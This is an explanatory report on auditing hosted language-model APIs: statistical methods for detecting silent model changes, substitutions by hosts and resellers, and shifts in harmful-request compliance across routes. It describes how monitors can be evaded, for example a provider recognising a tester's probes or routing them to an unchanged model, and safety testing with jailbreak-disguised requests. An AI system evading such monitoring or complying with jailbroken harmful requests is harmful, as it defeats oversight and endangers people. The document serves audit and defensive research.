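To find out whether 0.08 is more than noise, the tester runs a *permutation test*. She pools the twenty replies, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups of ten and calculates *S* again. If nothing changed between the weeks, the original grouping is equivalent to a random split. She repeats the shuffle many times, and the *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give an *S* at least as large as the original. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.08, then *p* = 0.003 and she can conclude that something changed.

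To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights and made 58 altered copies of each. They fine-tuned some copies for 1 to 512 steps, removed a fraction of the weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They scored each detection method by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the method gives a higher change score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

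| Method | What it sends | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | one prompt of one letter | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are for a tester who sends each method's prompts once an hour and pays GPT-4.1's prices. At that rate, collecting the ten replies for one side of a comparison takes ten hours.

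The cost advantage is far more certain than the advantage in accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.864 to 0.958 for log-probability tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra questions. But tracking was far better at detecting the smallest changes. It could reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions could do so only when about one in sixteen was removed. All the methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights and therefore changes the model much less.

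### What 189 endpoints showed

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million replies. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The endpoints were observed for a combined 42.8 years, so the rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

The alarm was much less sensitive than the benchmark test. It compared each 24-hour window with the one before and went off only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of 2.7. These thresholds kept false alarms down on noisy services, but many small updates would not have set off the alarm, so the study probably undercounts them.

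Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download and keep the weights. This is partly because most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models, but the rates also differ. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which mainly sell closed models, had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years. The other providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, about four times the rate. A company that hosts dozens of other developers' models has its own reasons to change hardware, software or numerical precision, even when the published weights stay the same.

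OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. If they had changed at the average rate, the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.3%. By this measure, OpenAI's models were more stable than most.

Nobody outside the providers could confirm the suspected changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about them in June and July 2025, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm, on a model hosted by Chutes, probably came from a cosmetic change in how the software converts tokens to text, since the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

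A provider can also block the method. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models requested through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. OpenAI does not return token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, so this kind of tracking is not possible for that model.

### Detecting changes from the words alone

Most services do not provide log-probabilities, which led to a second method, B3IT, that needs only the output tokens. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for *border inputs*, which are prompts where the model's top two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely.

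A tie makes the model very sensitive to small changes when the temperature is low. With two candidates whose scores differ by *d*, the sampling formula gives the leading token the probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)).

If the scores are tied, *d* = 0 and each token appears half the time. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.01. At *T* = 1, that token's probability rises to 50.2%, too small a change to notice. At *T* = 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and the other token almost never appears. On an ordinary prompt, where the best token leads by a full point, the model at this lower temperature would give the same token before and after the update.

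Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and small fluctuations between requests make near-ties behave like ties. A tester can find border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. On most of the services Chauvin and colleagues tried, this took fewer than 1,500 requests per border input. They found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints.

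The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. At every later check, the tester collects three new answers to each input and compares them with the original 50. On an expanded version of TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next best method that uses only tokens cost $67 to reach 0.88. After a confirmed change, the old border inputs may no longer produce ties, and the tester may have to search for new ones.

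Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched an entry in a public changelog. On January 29, 2026, Together AI had redirected requests for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to `Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512`, a newer model with twice as many weights. A customer who did not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model and receiving answers from the new one.

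Eight changes in 23 days is a yearly rate nearly three times that of the first field study. The two rates are not directly comparable because the second study used a different alarm and chose cheap endpoints, whose hosts may change their systems more often.

### Stability Monitor

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses the same prompts for every model, so it does not have to search for border inputs. It sends an endpoint 800 short requests and converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Together, these vectors form the endpoint's *behavioural fingerprint*.

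To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

*E* = 2·mean‖*X* − *Y*‖ − mean‖*X* − *X*′‖ − mean‖*Y* − *Y*′‖,

where *X* and *X*′ are answers from the earlier fingerprint and *Y* and *Y*′ are answers from the later one. The first term measures how far the old answers lie from the new ones, and the other two measure how much the answers vary within each fingerprint. If the model has not changed, the terms cancel out and *E* is close to zero. A permutation test then gives a *p*-value, as in log-probability tracking.

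Frequent checks increase the number of false alarms. A tester who compares fingerprints every four hours, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, would raise one about every three days. Stability Monitor instead combines the results of successive comparisons and reports a change only when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold. It then uses the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested Stability Monitor on models they hosted themselves. They changed one thing at a time: the model family, the model version, the serving software, the numerical precision (from 16 to 8 bits) and the temperature (from 0.7 to 0.6). Stability Monitor detected the first four changes at the next hourly fingerprint and the temperature change after 18 fingerprints. Each change triggered only one alarm. Leshin and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for longer periods without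 changes. A customer would need that rate before relying on the alarms.

They also monitored several hosts of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint showed no change, while almost every new fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. DeepInfra is unlikely to have replaced the model every few hours. As Leshin and colleagues point out, a host may spread requests over different kinds of machines, which makes it hard to tell a change from permanent instability.

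In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm for another host, Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware suppliers. Stability Monitor had correctly detected a change, but the alarm gave customers no reason to think the model had become more or less safe.

### The codes OpenAI returns

Providers could make much of this monitoring unnecessary by reporting the configuration themselves. OpenAI came close with the `system_fingerprint` code that its older API returns, which, according to OpenAI's documentation, identifies the backend configuration that served the request. The code is a label that OpenAI assigns, not a behavioural fingerprint derived from the model's answers.

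Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They queried six model names from one account in the United States, always with the same prompt, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed. They sent the request 100 times in each measurement. Since only the time and the model name varied on their side, they attribute the differences within each name to OpenAI's systems.

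| Model name requested | Distinct codes | Share of the commonest code |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` | 223 | 7.2% |

Two `gpt-4.1` answers picked at random from the two months would have the same code at most 7.2% of the time, and the rate was only slightly higher for the dated snapshots. An auditor who recorded the code with her test results would therefore rarely see it again, even a few minutes later.

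A changed code shows that the serving configuration changed, but not that the weights changed or that the model behaves differently. OpenAI has not explained exactly what the code covers, so a new value could reflect a software update or a different group of servers. In the log-probability tracking study, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` showed no detectable change between June and December 2025, which gives some reason to think that most of the variation is harmless. The two studies cover different months and the tracking alarm ignored small shifts, but such a stable record would be very hard to reconcile with 129 different versions of the weights in two months.

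Outsiders could still use the codes to check a provider's statement about an alias. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 codes with the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. This fits OpenAI's statement in its documentation that the alias pointed to the August snapshot. OpenAI has since marked the metadata field containing the codes as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not include it.

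### Why measuring the effect on safety costs more

After an alarm, a tester knows that the served system has changed, but she still has to find out whether it has become more dangerous. Some evidence suggests that harmful behaviour can change under a fixed name. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

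Measuring such an effect takes many more answers than detecting a change. Suppose an old version carries out a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of harmful requests and a new version carries out *p*<sub>2</sub>. The number of prompts a tester needs for each version is approximately

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)².

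The first term depends on how certain the tester wants to be. With *z*<sub>α/2</sub> = 1.96, she accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none. With *z*<sub>β</sub> = 0.84, she has an 80% chance of finding a real difference of the assumed size. The square of the sum of these two values is about 7.85.

If the harmful compliance rate rises from 1% to 3%, then

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.02² ≈ 765.

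If the rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 3%, a tester who sends 765 prompts to each version would expect about 8 harmful answers from the old version and 23 from the new one. If the rate rises only to 1.5%, she needs about 7,700 prompts for each version, because 765 would produce roughly 8 harmful answers from the old version and 11 from the new one, a gap that chance easily produces. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. On that basis alone, a difference one quarter as large would need 16 times as many prompts, but the lower rate in the new version reduces this to about 10 times.

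Nobody runs such a test every hour because it would be too expensive. Using Chauvin and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4.1 of 300 tokens per answer and $12 per million tokens, 765 answers cost about $2.75. Hourly tests would cost about $24,000 a year, excluding grading, compared with 14 cents for log-probability tracking.

Part of the saving comes from getting more information in each reply. A harmful request gives the tester a single yes or no, and at a rate of 1% almost every answer is "no". A log-probability reply contains up to 20 precise numbers. In the earlier example, one token's probability fell from 73% to 70%. A tester who could only count how often that token appeared would need about 3,500 answers from each version to detect the difference reliably, whereas ten sets of log-probabilities can be enough if the server's noise is low. The tracker can also use almost any prompt, even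 the letter "x", because changing a model's weights usually affects its answers to everything, while a safety tester has to use prompts that could reveal the harm.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but in many safety tests they aren't, because the same question is asked in several wordings. Kaplan uses six paraphrases of most questions and treats each group of six as one unit. In the extreme case where all six always got the same result, 765 answers would contain only as much information as 128. Asking both versions the same questions helps the tester, because a question that is unusually easy to refuse then affects both rates.

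Kaplan also recommends testing the measurement itself by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. A study might report that the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. By the formula above, reliably detecting that rise would take about 4,050 prompts per version. Without a same-model comparison, readers cannot tell how much of the rise came from random variation in the model's answers or from mistakes by the AI system that graded them. In Kaplan's experiments on two small models, most of the noise came from the model being tested, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

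Chauvin and colleagues suggest running log-probability tracking, the cheaper test, continuously and starting a fuller investigation when it raises an alarm. If alarms came at the average rate in their field study, a tester would have to repeat her safety test about once a year for each endpoint.

This arrangement fails if a change affects safety without affecting the replies to the monitoring prompts. Chauvin and colleagues argue that nearly all realistic changes alter the first token's probabilities, which is plausible for new weights or a new system prompt. But a safety filter lets most requests through untouched, so if a provider loosened its filter for questions about explosives, the reply to "x" would stay the same. A router that sends difficult requests to one model and simple ones to another could also hide a change, because "x" might never reach the model that had changed. A provider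 that wanted to hide an update could even recognise a customer who sends a single letter every hour and keep serving them the old system. A tester who cares about dangerous requests therefore has to include some in her regular checks, and repeat the full safety test from time to time even when monitoring has detected no change.

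## Comparing services that offer the same model

Monitoring one service reveals changes, but not whether the host has served the wrong model from the first day. To detect that, a tester has to compare the host's outputs with those of a copy she trusts. If the weights are public, she can download them and run the model herself. Otherwise, the best reference is usually the developer's own API, which may itself change during the test.

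### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, to the reference copy and the host, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The tester then checks whether answers from the two services differ more than answers from a single service differ from each other.

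Let *k*(*a*, *b*) be the share of positions at which answers *a* and *b* have the same token. For each prompt, the distance between the two services is

*D* = mean *k*(*X*, *X*′) + mean *k*(*Y*, *Y*′) − 2·mean *k*(*X*, *Y*),

where *X* and *X*′ are answers from the reference copy and *Y* and *Y*′ are answers from the host. This is the energy distance used by Stability Monitor turned around, with similarity in place of distance.

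Suppose the reference copy answers "Paris is lovely today" and "Paris is lovely now", while the host answers "Paris was cold today" and "Paris was cold now". Two answers from the same service agree in three of four positions, so the first two terms are both 0.75. Answers from different services agree in an average of 1.5 positions out of four, or 0.375, which gives *D* = 0.75. If both services ran the same model, *D* would be close to zero. A permutation test, as in log-probability tracking, shows whether the distance is larger than chance would produce.

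A tester gets some information from every pair of answers by counting the positions where they match. She would need far more answers if she counted only identical pairs, because two 50-token answers from the same model are rarely identical.

Gao and colleagues first tried the method on copies of models they had altered themselves. The models continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. With ten answers per snippet, the test detected quantised and watermarked copies with a median probability of 77.4%. (A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text.) The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test used only Wikipedia text, so fine-tuning evidently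 affects behaviour well outside the subject of the training data.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving versions of Meta's Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. Hosts commonly use either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both versions. Eleven of the 31 failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. At the error rate they had set, chance alone would produce fewer than one failure on average. Each audit of a single endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

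Three of the eleven passed on Wikipedia text and failed only on coding tasks or general instructions, so a host that looks faithful on one kind of prompt may not be faithful on another. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, although it was one of only two hosts that disclosed a relevant optimisation, in its case quantisation. Either the test missed the quantisation or Together was not using it on those endpoints. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

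The size of a deviation is a poor guide to its cause. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which suggests a different model. However, the sample answers that Gao and colleagues print are consistent with unchanged weights run at a lower temperature. When asked to continue a citation of a book of interviews, the reference copy gave varying details, while Perplexity's endpoint named the same publisher and year all three times. The distance was also only moderately related to quality, explaining about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed on coding tasks.

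These results are over two years old and describe models that most customers have since replaced. Later methods mostly address the test's weaknesses. For example, a dishonest host might recognise a tester who repeatedly sends the same 25 prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that avoids such patterns. The tester uses her own copy of the model to score the host's answer, then ranks it among her copy's answers to the same prompt. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that cluster at one end reveal a difference.

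### Checks that a quantised copy can pass

The easiest check is to run a benchmark and compare the score with the developer's. Cai and colleagues (2025) found that this fails to detect quantised substitutes because they score nearly the same as the originals. Similar scores are expected, since companies quantise models because the copies do ordinary tasks almost as well. A host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

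Asking a model for its name doesn't show whether a service has altered or replaced it. A quantised copy has learned the same answer as the original, and an unrelated model can be instructed to give it. Classifiers that identify models by writing style have little evidence to use when a copy differs from the original only in how its weights are rounded. Cai and colleagues found that statistical comparisons of answers, such as Model Equality Testing, still detected substitution under some attempts at evasion but not others. Comparing log probabilities gave stronger guarantees, but this is possible only when the host returns them.

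A quantised copy of a model can get the same benchmark score as the original but fail an equality test, because a benchmark scores each answer only as right or wrong, while an equality test compares the wording. Two models can solve the same 80% of problems and phrase every solution differently. A failed equality test therefore doesn't show that the host's model is worse or less safe.

### When only some requests go to another model

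A host can also save money by sending only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. If it sends one in ten, nine tenths of the answers are still genuine and the average barely changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports that Cai and colleagues saw such cases as a reason to rely on trusted hardware instead. It proposes a method, IRIS, that estimates the fraction from the text of the answers alone.

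A tester using IRIS requests random digits or short random strings. Language models are bad at randomness in different ways. One may overuse certain digits, while another may avoid repeating the last one. Before the audit, the tester collects answers from a trusted reference and from a library of possible substitutes, and trains a classifier on them. During the audit, the classifier estimates the probability that each answer came from the genuine model. An answer very untypical of the genuine model counts as a *tell*.

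Suppose the genuine model produces tells at rate *α* and the substitute at rate *q*. If a fraction *ε* of requests goes to the substitute, the overall rate is *f* = (1 − *ε*)*α* + *εq*, and so

*ε* = (*f* − *α*) / (*q* − *α*).

If the genuine model produces tells 2% of the time, the substitute 62% and the audited host 20%, then *ε* = 0.18/0.60 = 30%.

The number of requests depends on how rare tells are in the genuine model. If they almost never occur there, a single one is enough to raise suspicion. The chance of seeing none in *m* answers is (1 − *εq*)<sup>*m*</sup>, and to keep it below *δ* the tester needs about

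*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

requests. For a substitute that receives 10% of requests and produces tells half the time, a 5% risk of missing it requires 60. Halving the fraction doubles that number. But if the genuine model often gives similar answers, the number grows with the inverse square of *ε*, so halving the fraction quadruples it.

Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 models available through OpenRouter, simulating a dishonest host by mixing real answers from two models. For a typical pair, the number of requests needed fell as the substituted share rose:

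| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 64 |
| 10% | about 32 |
| 20% | about 16 |
| 40% | about 8 |

With this many answers, a mixed service scores as more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time. An auditor who accuses a host needs a lower rate of false alarms, which requires more data. In a more realistic audit with 80 requests, IRIS detected a 30% substitution in 85% of cases and wrongly flagged an honest service in 1.7%. Its estimates of the substituted fraction were off by about four percentage points.

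The 85% applies to only 218 of the 272 possible pairs of claimed model and substitute. In the other 54, the two models' random answers were too similar. Many of these pairs were closely related models, such as two Qwen models, and in others the claimed model's answers had no distinctive pattern. If the audit missed all 54, the detection rate over all pairs would be about 68%. This gap is serious because a host that wants to save money has good reason to substitute a smaller model from the same family, whose answers customers are less likely to question.

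IRIS can also detect a substitute that is missing from the library, at a slightly lower rate of 78%, but it then gives only a minimum for the share of requests affected. The tester must also trust the reference. If the developer has updated its own API since the tester built her library, an honest host still running the old version could appear to be cheating.

Zhang and colleagues also compared several OpenRouter hosts of one open-weight model and could tell the two hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairings. They attribute the differences to quantisation and to the low-level software that runs the calculations. Comparing two hosts can't show which of them departs from the published weights.

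The audit excludes temperature changes by design, on the grounds that a host billing by the token gains nothing from them. In one check, IRIS estimated the substituted share at 4% after a change of temperature and 53% after a change of model. This difference makes an alarm easier to interpret, but a customer who needs the exact settings used in a safety test has to check them some other way.

### Unofficial resellers

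OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell API access to customers in some countries, including China, and their prices are high for students and small laboratories. Resellers sell to both groups and claim to pass their requests on to the official model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services *shadow APIs*.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the published code of papers accepted at two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 sent requests to at least one shadow API. The researchers then looked for the addresses of these APIs in other projects and found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services.

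The researchers then tested eight models on three popular services, which they call A, E and H, between September and December 2025. The largest gap was for Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from the American medical licensing exam. Google's own API answered 83.82% correctly, while the three services averaged 36.95% and the worst scored 47.21 percentage points below Google. On legal questions, the services scored 40 to 43 points below Google's API with the same model. On mathematics and science, service E averaged within three points of the official APIs.

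To identify the models, they used LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations of model and service (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised:

| Model requested | Closest match, by service |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o (A), Qwen2.5-7B (H) |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B (A and E) |
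| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 (H) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash (A and E) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 (A), Gemma-2-9B (H) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat (A and H) |

Another three (12.5%) matched the right model but were unusually far from the official service's answers.

The paper presents the failures as deception, which is the obvious explanation for some of them. A customer who pays for GPT-5 and gets answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, has probably not received GPT-5. But four of the eleven matches were to a larger or newer model than the one requested, which a motive of saving money would not easily explain. DeepSeek-V3-0324 is a March 2025 release that DeepSeek once served as `deepseek-chat`, so that service may have been running an old version. Fingerprints can also be wrong. LLMmap was right 96% of the time on test services whose models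 Zhang and colleagues knew, which would mean about one error in 24.

They therefore also ran Model Equality Testing, which agreed with LLMmap in 40 of 54 comparisons. Its accuracy on the known services was 88.3%. Some disagreement is expected because the two methods test for different things. For example, a service that runs the advertised model with different settings can pass LLMmap's fingerprint test but fail the equality test.

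A service can match the advertised model's fingerprint and still perform badly. All three services offering Gemini 2.5 Flash did so, with very low scores on the medical questions that were within a point of one another. Three independent substitutions are unlikely to have produced such similar scores. A shared supplier or setting seems more likely, perhaps a setting that limited the model's reasoning or cut its answers short, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

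To compare safety, the researchers sent harmful requests disguised with four known jailbreaks and had another model score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. Against one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on Google's API but only about 0.67 on the shadow APIs. Someone who tested the model through a reseller would have concluded that it was safer than it was. The error can also go the other way. Against a different jailbreak, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 on service A and 0.02 on OpenAI's API, though both scores are so close to zero that the difference may mean little.

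A lower harmfulness score may not reflect better safety training. A model that doesn't understand a disguised request can't carry it out, and these services had also failed most of the medical questions. Data from three services over four months can't show how common each kind of error is in this market, especially as the services often change suppliers without notice.

### One Gemini name, two routes

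The resellers had no permission to sell the models they offered, but OpenRouter is an established company, and the LessWrong experiment mentioned earlier found a large difference in safety between it and Google's own API. On June 11, 2026, the experiment's author sent 100 harmful requests to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` through both services at the same time, with identical prompts and settings. Eleven models from different developers graded the answers. By the median grade, the system behind OpenRouter complied with 57% of the requests and the one behind Google's API with 12%. All eleven graders found a higher compliance rate for OpenRouter.

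The author also used a simpler measure, which counted answers containing an explicit label of acceptance. This gave 57% for OpenRouter and 6% for Google. A program can detect the label, so the count involves no judgement, but it missed some harmful answers from Google's route, which usually answered in ordinary prose without a label.

Almost all of the gap came from requests in the middle range of severity. Of the 14 most dangerous requests, such as those about explosives and poisons, OpenRouter's route accepted two and Google's accepted one. Of the other 85 requests that could be compared, on topics such as fraud, hacking and misinformation, OpenRouter's route accepted 55 and Google's accepted five. The two systems seem to have different thresholds for refusal.

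OpenRouter reported using a dated version, `gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219`. Over twelve days, the acceptance rate under that same version name was 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and finally 19%. These figures come from the label count, so the comparable Google figure is 6%, not the graders' 12%. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 100 requests in each run, the difference of 38 percentage points between the first and last runs is more than five times its standard error.

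A change in routing could account for some of the drop in the acceptance rate. On June 23, the author sent the requests separately to two routes that OpenRouter labels as Google's Vertex and AI Studio services. The acceptance rate was 27% on Vertex and 2% on AI Studio, so moving traffic from Vertex to AI Studio would have lowered the overall rate. But no mix of these two rates could produce the earlier 57%, so unless a third route was in use then, at least one of the two had also changed.

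Several checks narrow down the cause. When the author ran the comparison with OpenRouter on both sides, the gap disappeared, with each side accepting 16 of the 83 comparable requests. Turning off the safety filters that Google lets customers adjust made no real difference, with three of 100 requests accepted, compared with four of 80 at the default setting. A "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the author's prompt appeared in 73% of refusals from Google's own API, 11% of those on the AI Studio route and none on the Vertex route. This suggests hidden instructions that vary by route, though the model may also have learned the rule in training or made it up.

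The study has one author and covers one model name through one router, and outsiders cannot verify the router's route labels. In the main runs, each request was sent once per route at temperature 1, so individual results are noisy. When the author repeated 20 requests five times on each of the two labelled routes, the Vertex route complied at least as often as the other on every request, so the direction of that gap is fairly reliable. The author also checked 32 answers by hand and agreed with the graders on all of them, but no second person confirmed these judgements. The study shows how large a difference can be under one name, but it does not measure how often such differences occur.

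### Moonshot's checks of Kimi K2 hosts

A developer that publishes its model's weights has its own reasons to check the companies that host the model, since customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI released its *K2 Vendor Verifier* for this purpose. It focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software, such as a calendar or a database. Each call must follow a prescribed format, called a schema, or the software rejects it.

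EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a version of the check for a general evaluation program. The tester sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and compares the host's decisions with those of the official API. The test measures whether the host's model calls a tool in the same cases and whether its calls are valid. A host can do well on validity and still differ in when it uses tools.

In Moonshot's results for Kimi K2 Thinking, dated November 15, 2025, the official API made 1,958 tool calls and Fireworks made 1,703, or 13% fewer. Every call from both was valid. Agreement on when to call a tool is measured by the F1 score,

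*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*B* / (*O* + *H*),

where *O* and *H* are the numbers of prompts on which the official API and the host call a tool, and *B* is the number on which both do. Even if Moonshot's API had also called a tool in every case where Fireworks did, the score could be no higher than 2 × 1,703 / (1,958 + 1,703) = 93%. Perfect agreement is too much to expect at temperature 1. For Moonshot's own faster service, the table gives a similarity of only "at least 73%".

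An ordinary software fault might well make customers suspect a host of serving a cheaper model. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, published by the project behind the widely used serving program vLLM, describes how a developer ran an earlier Kimi K2 model with the program's default settings. On Moonshot's API, 4,000 test prompts had produced 1,286 tool calls with no format errors. The developer's copy used weights downloaded from Moonshot's public page, but its tool calling was broken.

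Moonshot AI received complaints about strange benchmark results for K2 Thinking, and its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* similarly attributes a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. In response, the company enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a fixed value for one other sampling setting in its own API's thinking mode. It then compared outside hosts with the official service and found widespread differences.

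With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI released a broader tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, whose tests each target a particular kind of fault. A preliminary test checks that the host enforces the required settings, and the host must pass it before the other tests begin. Two image tests check how the host prepares visual input. Another test uses competition mathematics problems that require very long answers, because errors from quantisation or faulty memory handling may not show up in short ones. The remaining tests cover tool calling and programming, though Moonshot has not published the programming test.

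The official API scores 98.4% on the mathematics problems, which gives hosts a score to match. A complete run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each. Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so they can test before release, and has promised a public leaderboard of hosts' results. None of the six tests measures whether a host's copy refuses harmful requests, so a copy could pass them all and still comply with such requests more or less often than the official API does.

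### Substitution, faults and legitimate differences

A host's answers may differ from the reference because the host serves another model to save money, has made a mistake, or has added a safety filter that its customers want. These causes call for very different responses, but the tests only partly distinguish them.

| What differs | How a tester can detect it | What it may be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
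| Model from another family | Fingerprinting, IRIS | A model trained to imitate it |
| Numerical precision | Equality tests, log probabilities | Different chips or serving software |
| Sampling settings | Equality tests, direct checks of the settings | Lower precision or further training |
| Format of prompts or tool calls | Replayed tool calls | A weaker model |
| Filter or hidden instructions | Harmful requests sent by both routes | Different weights |

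The tests are best at detecting a completely different model. When the fingerprint of a supposed GPT-5 resembles GLM-4-9B, and an equality test also rejects a match with GPT-5, a configuration fault is an unlikely explanation. The evidence is weaker if the host has tried to hide the swap. Zhang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a study showing that a weaker model can be fine-tuned to pass as a stronger one in fingerprint tests.

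Lower precision is harder to identify because different hardware or software can change the answers in a similar way. Even when quantisation is certain, it may be legitimate, because some hosts publish the precision they use, as Together AI does for `gpt-oss-120b`. An equality test cannot distinguish such a host from one that advertises full precision but serves 4-bit weights, so the tester has to compare the result with what the host promised.

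Comparing safety filters requires harmful requests, because Wikipedia text, random digits and the letter "x" are all unlikely to trigger one. The tester should look at how requests fail as well as how often. In the Gemini experiment, Google's API returned no model output for one request about a biological weapon, while the same request through OpenRouter produced a written refusal. An empty response or an error code suggests a separate filter, but a written refusal could come from the model's weights, from hidden instructions or from a filter that supplies standard wording.

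These tests cannot establish intent, because a wrong setting and deliberate cost-cutting may produce identical answers. Price is no guide either, since it did not predict how much accuracy a service lost across the 24 combinations in the shadow API audit. Finding out why an endpoint deviates requires asking the host and seeing its deployment records. Hardware attestation could replace some of the trust in the host with proof, but only for the parts of the served system that the signed statement covers.

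## Experiments on quantised copies and small updates

A quantised copy that matches the original on benchmarks may still differ in which requests it refuses. Researchers have studied this by quantising open-weight models themselves and giving both versions the same harmful prompts. These experiments can isolate the effect of quantisation because everything else stays fixed, but they do not measure how often hosts serve quantised copies.

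### How rounding can turn a refusal into compliance

Quantisation replaces each weight *w* with the nearest multiple of a step *s*:

*w*′ = *s* × round(*w*/*s*).

With a step of 0.1, the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.08 and 0.02 round to 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.0. The computer stores only the whole numbers 7, −3, 1 and 0, plus the step. Four bits can represent sixteen whole numbers, such as −8 to 7, so 0.1 is about the smallest step that still reaches 0.70. Eight bits can represent 256 whole numbers, which allows a step of about 0.0055 and makes the largest possible rounding error about 18 times smaller.

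Software usually quantises weights in small groups, often of 32 or 64, and gives each group its own step. One large weight therefore makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the first weight were 1.40 instead of 0.70, the step would be 0.2, and 0.08 would round to zero. Some methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, first run sample text, called *calibration data*, through the model to find a rounding that changes its answers less.

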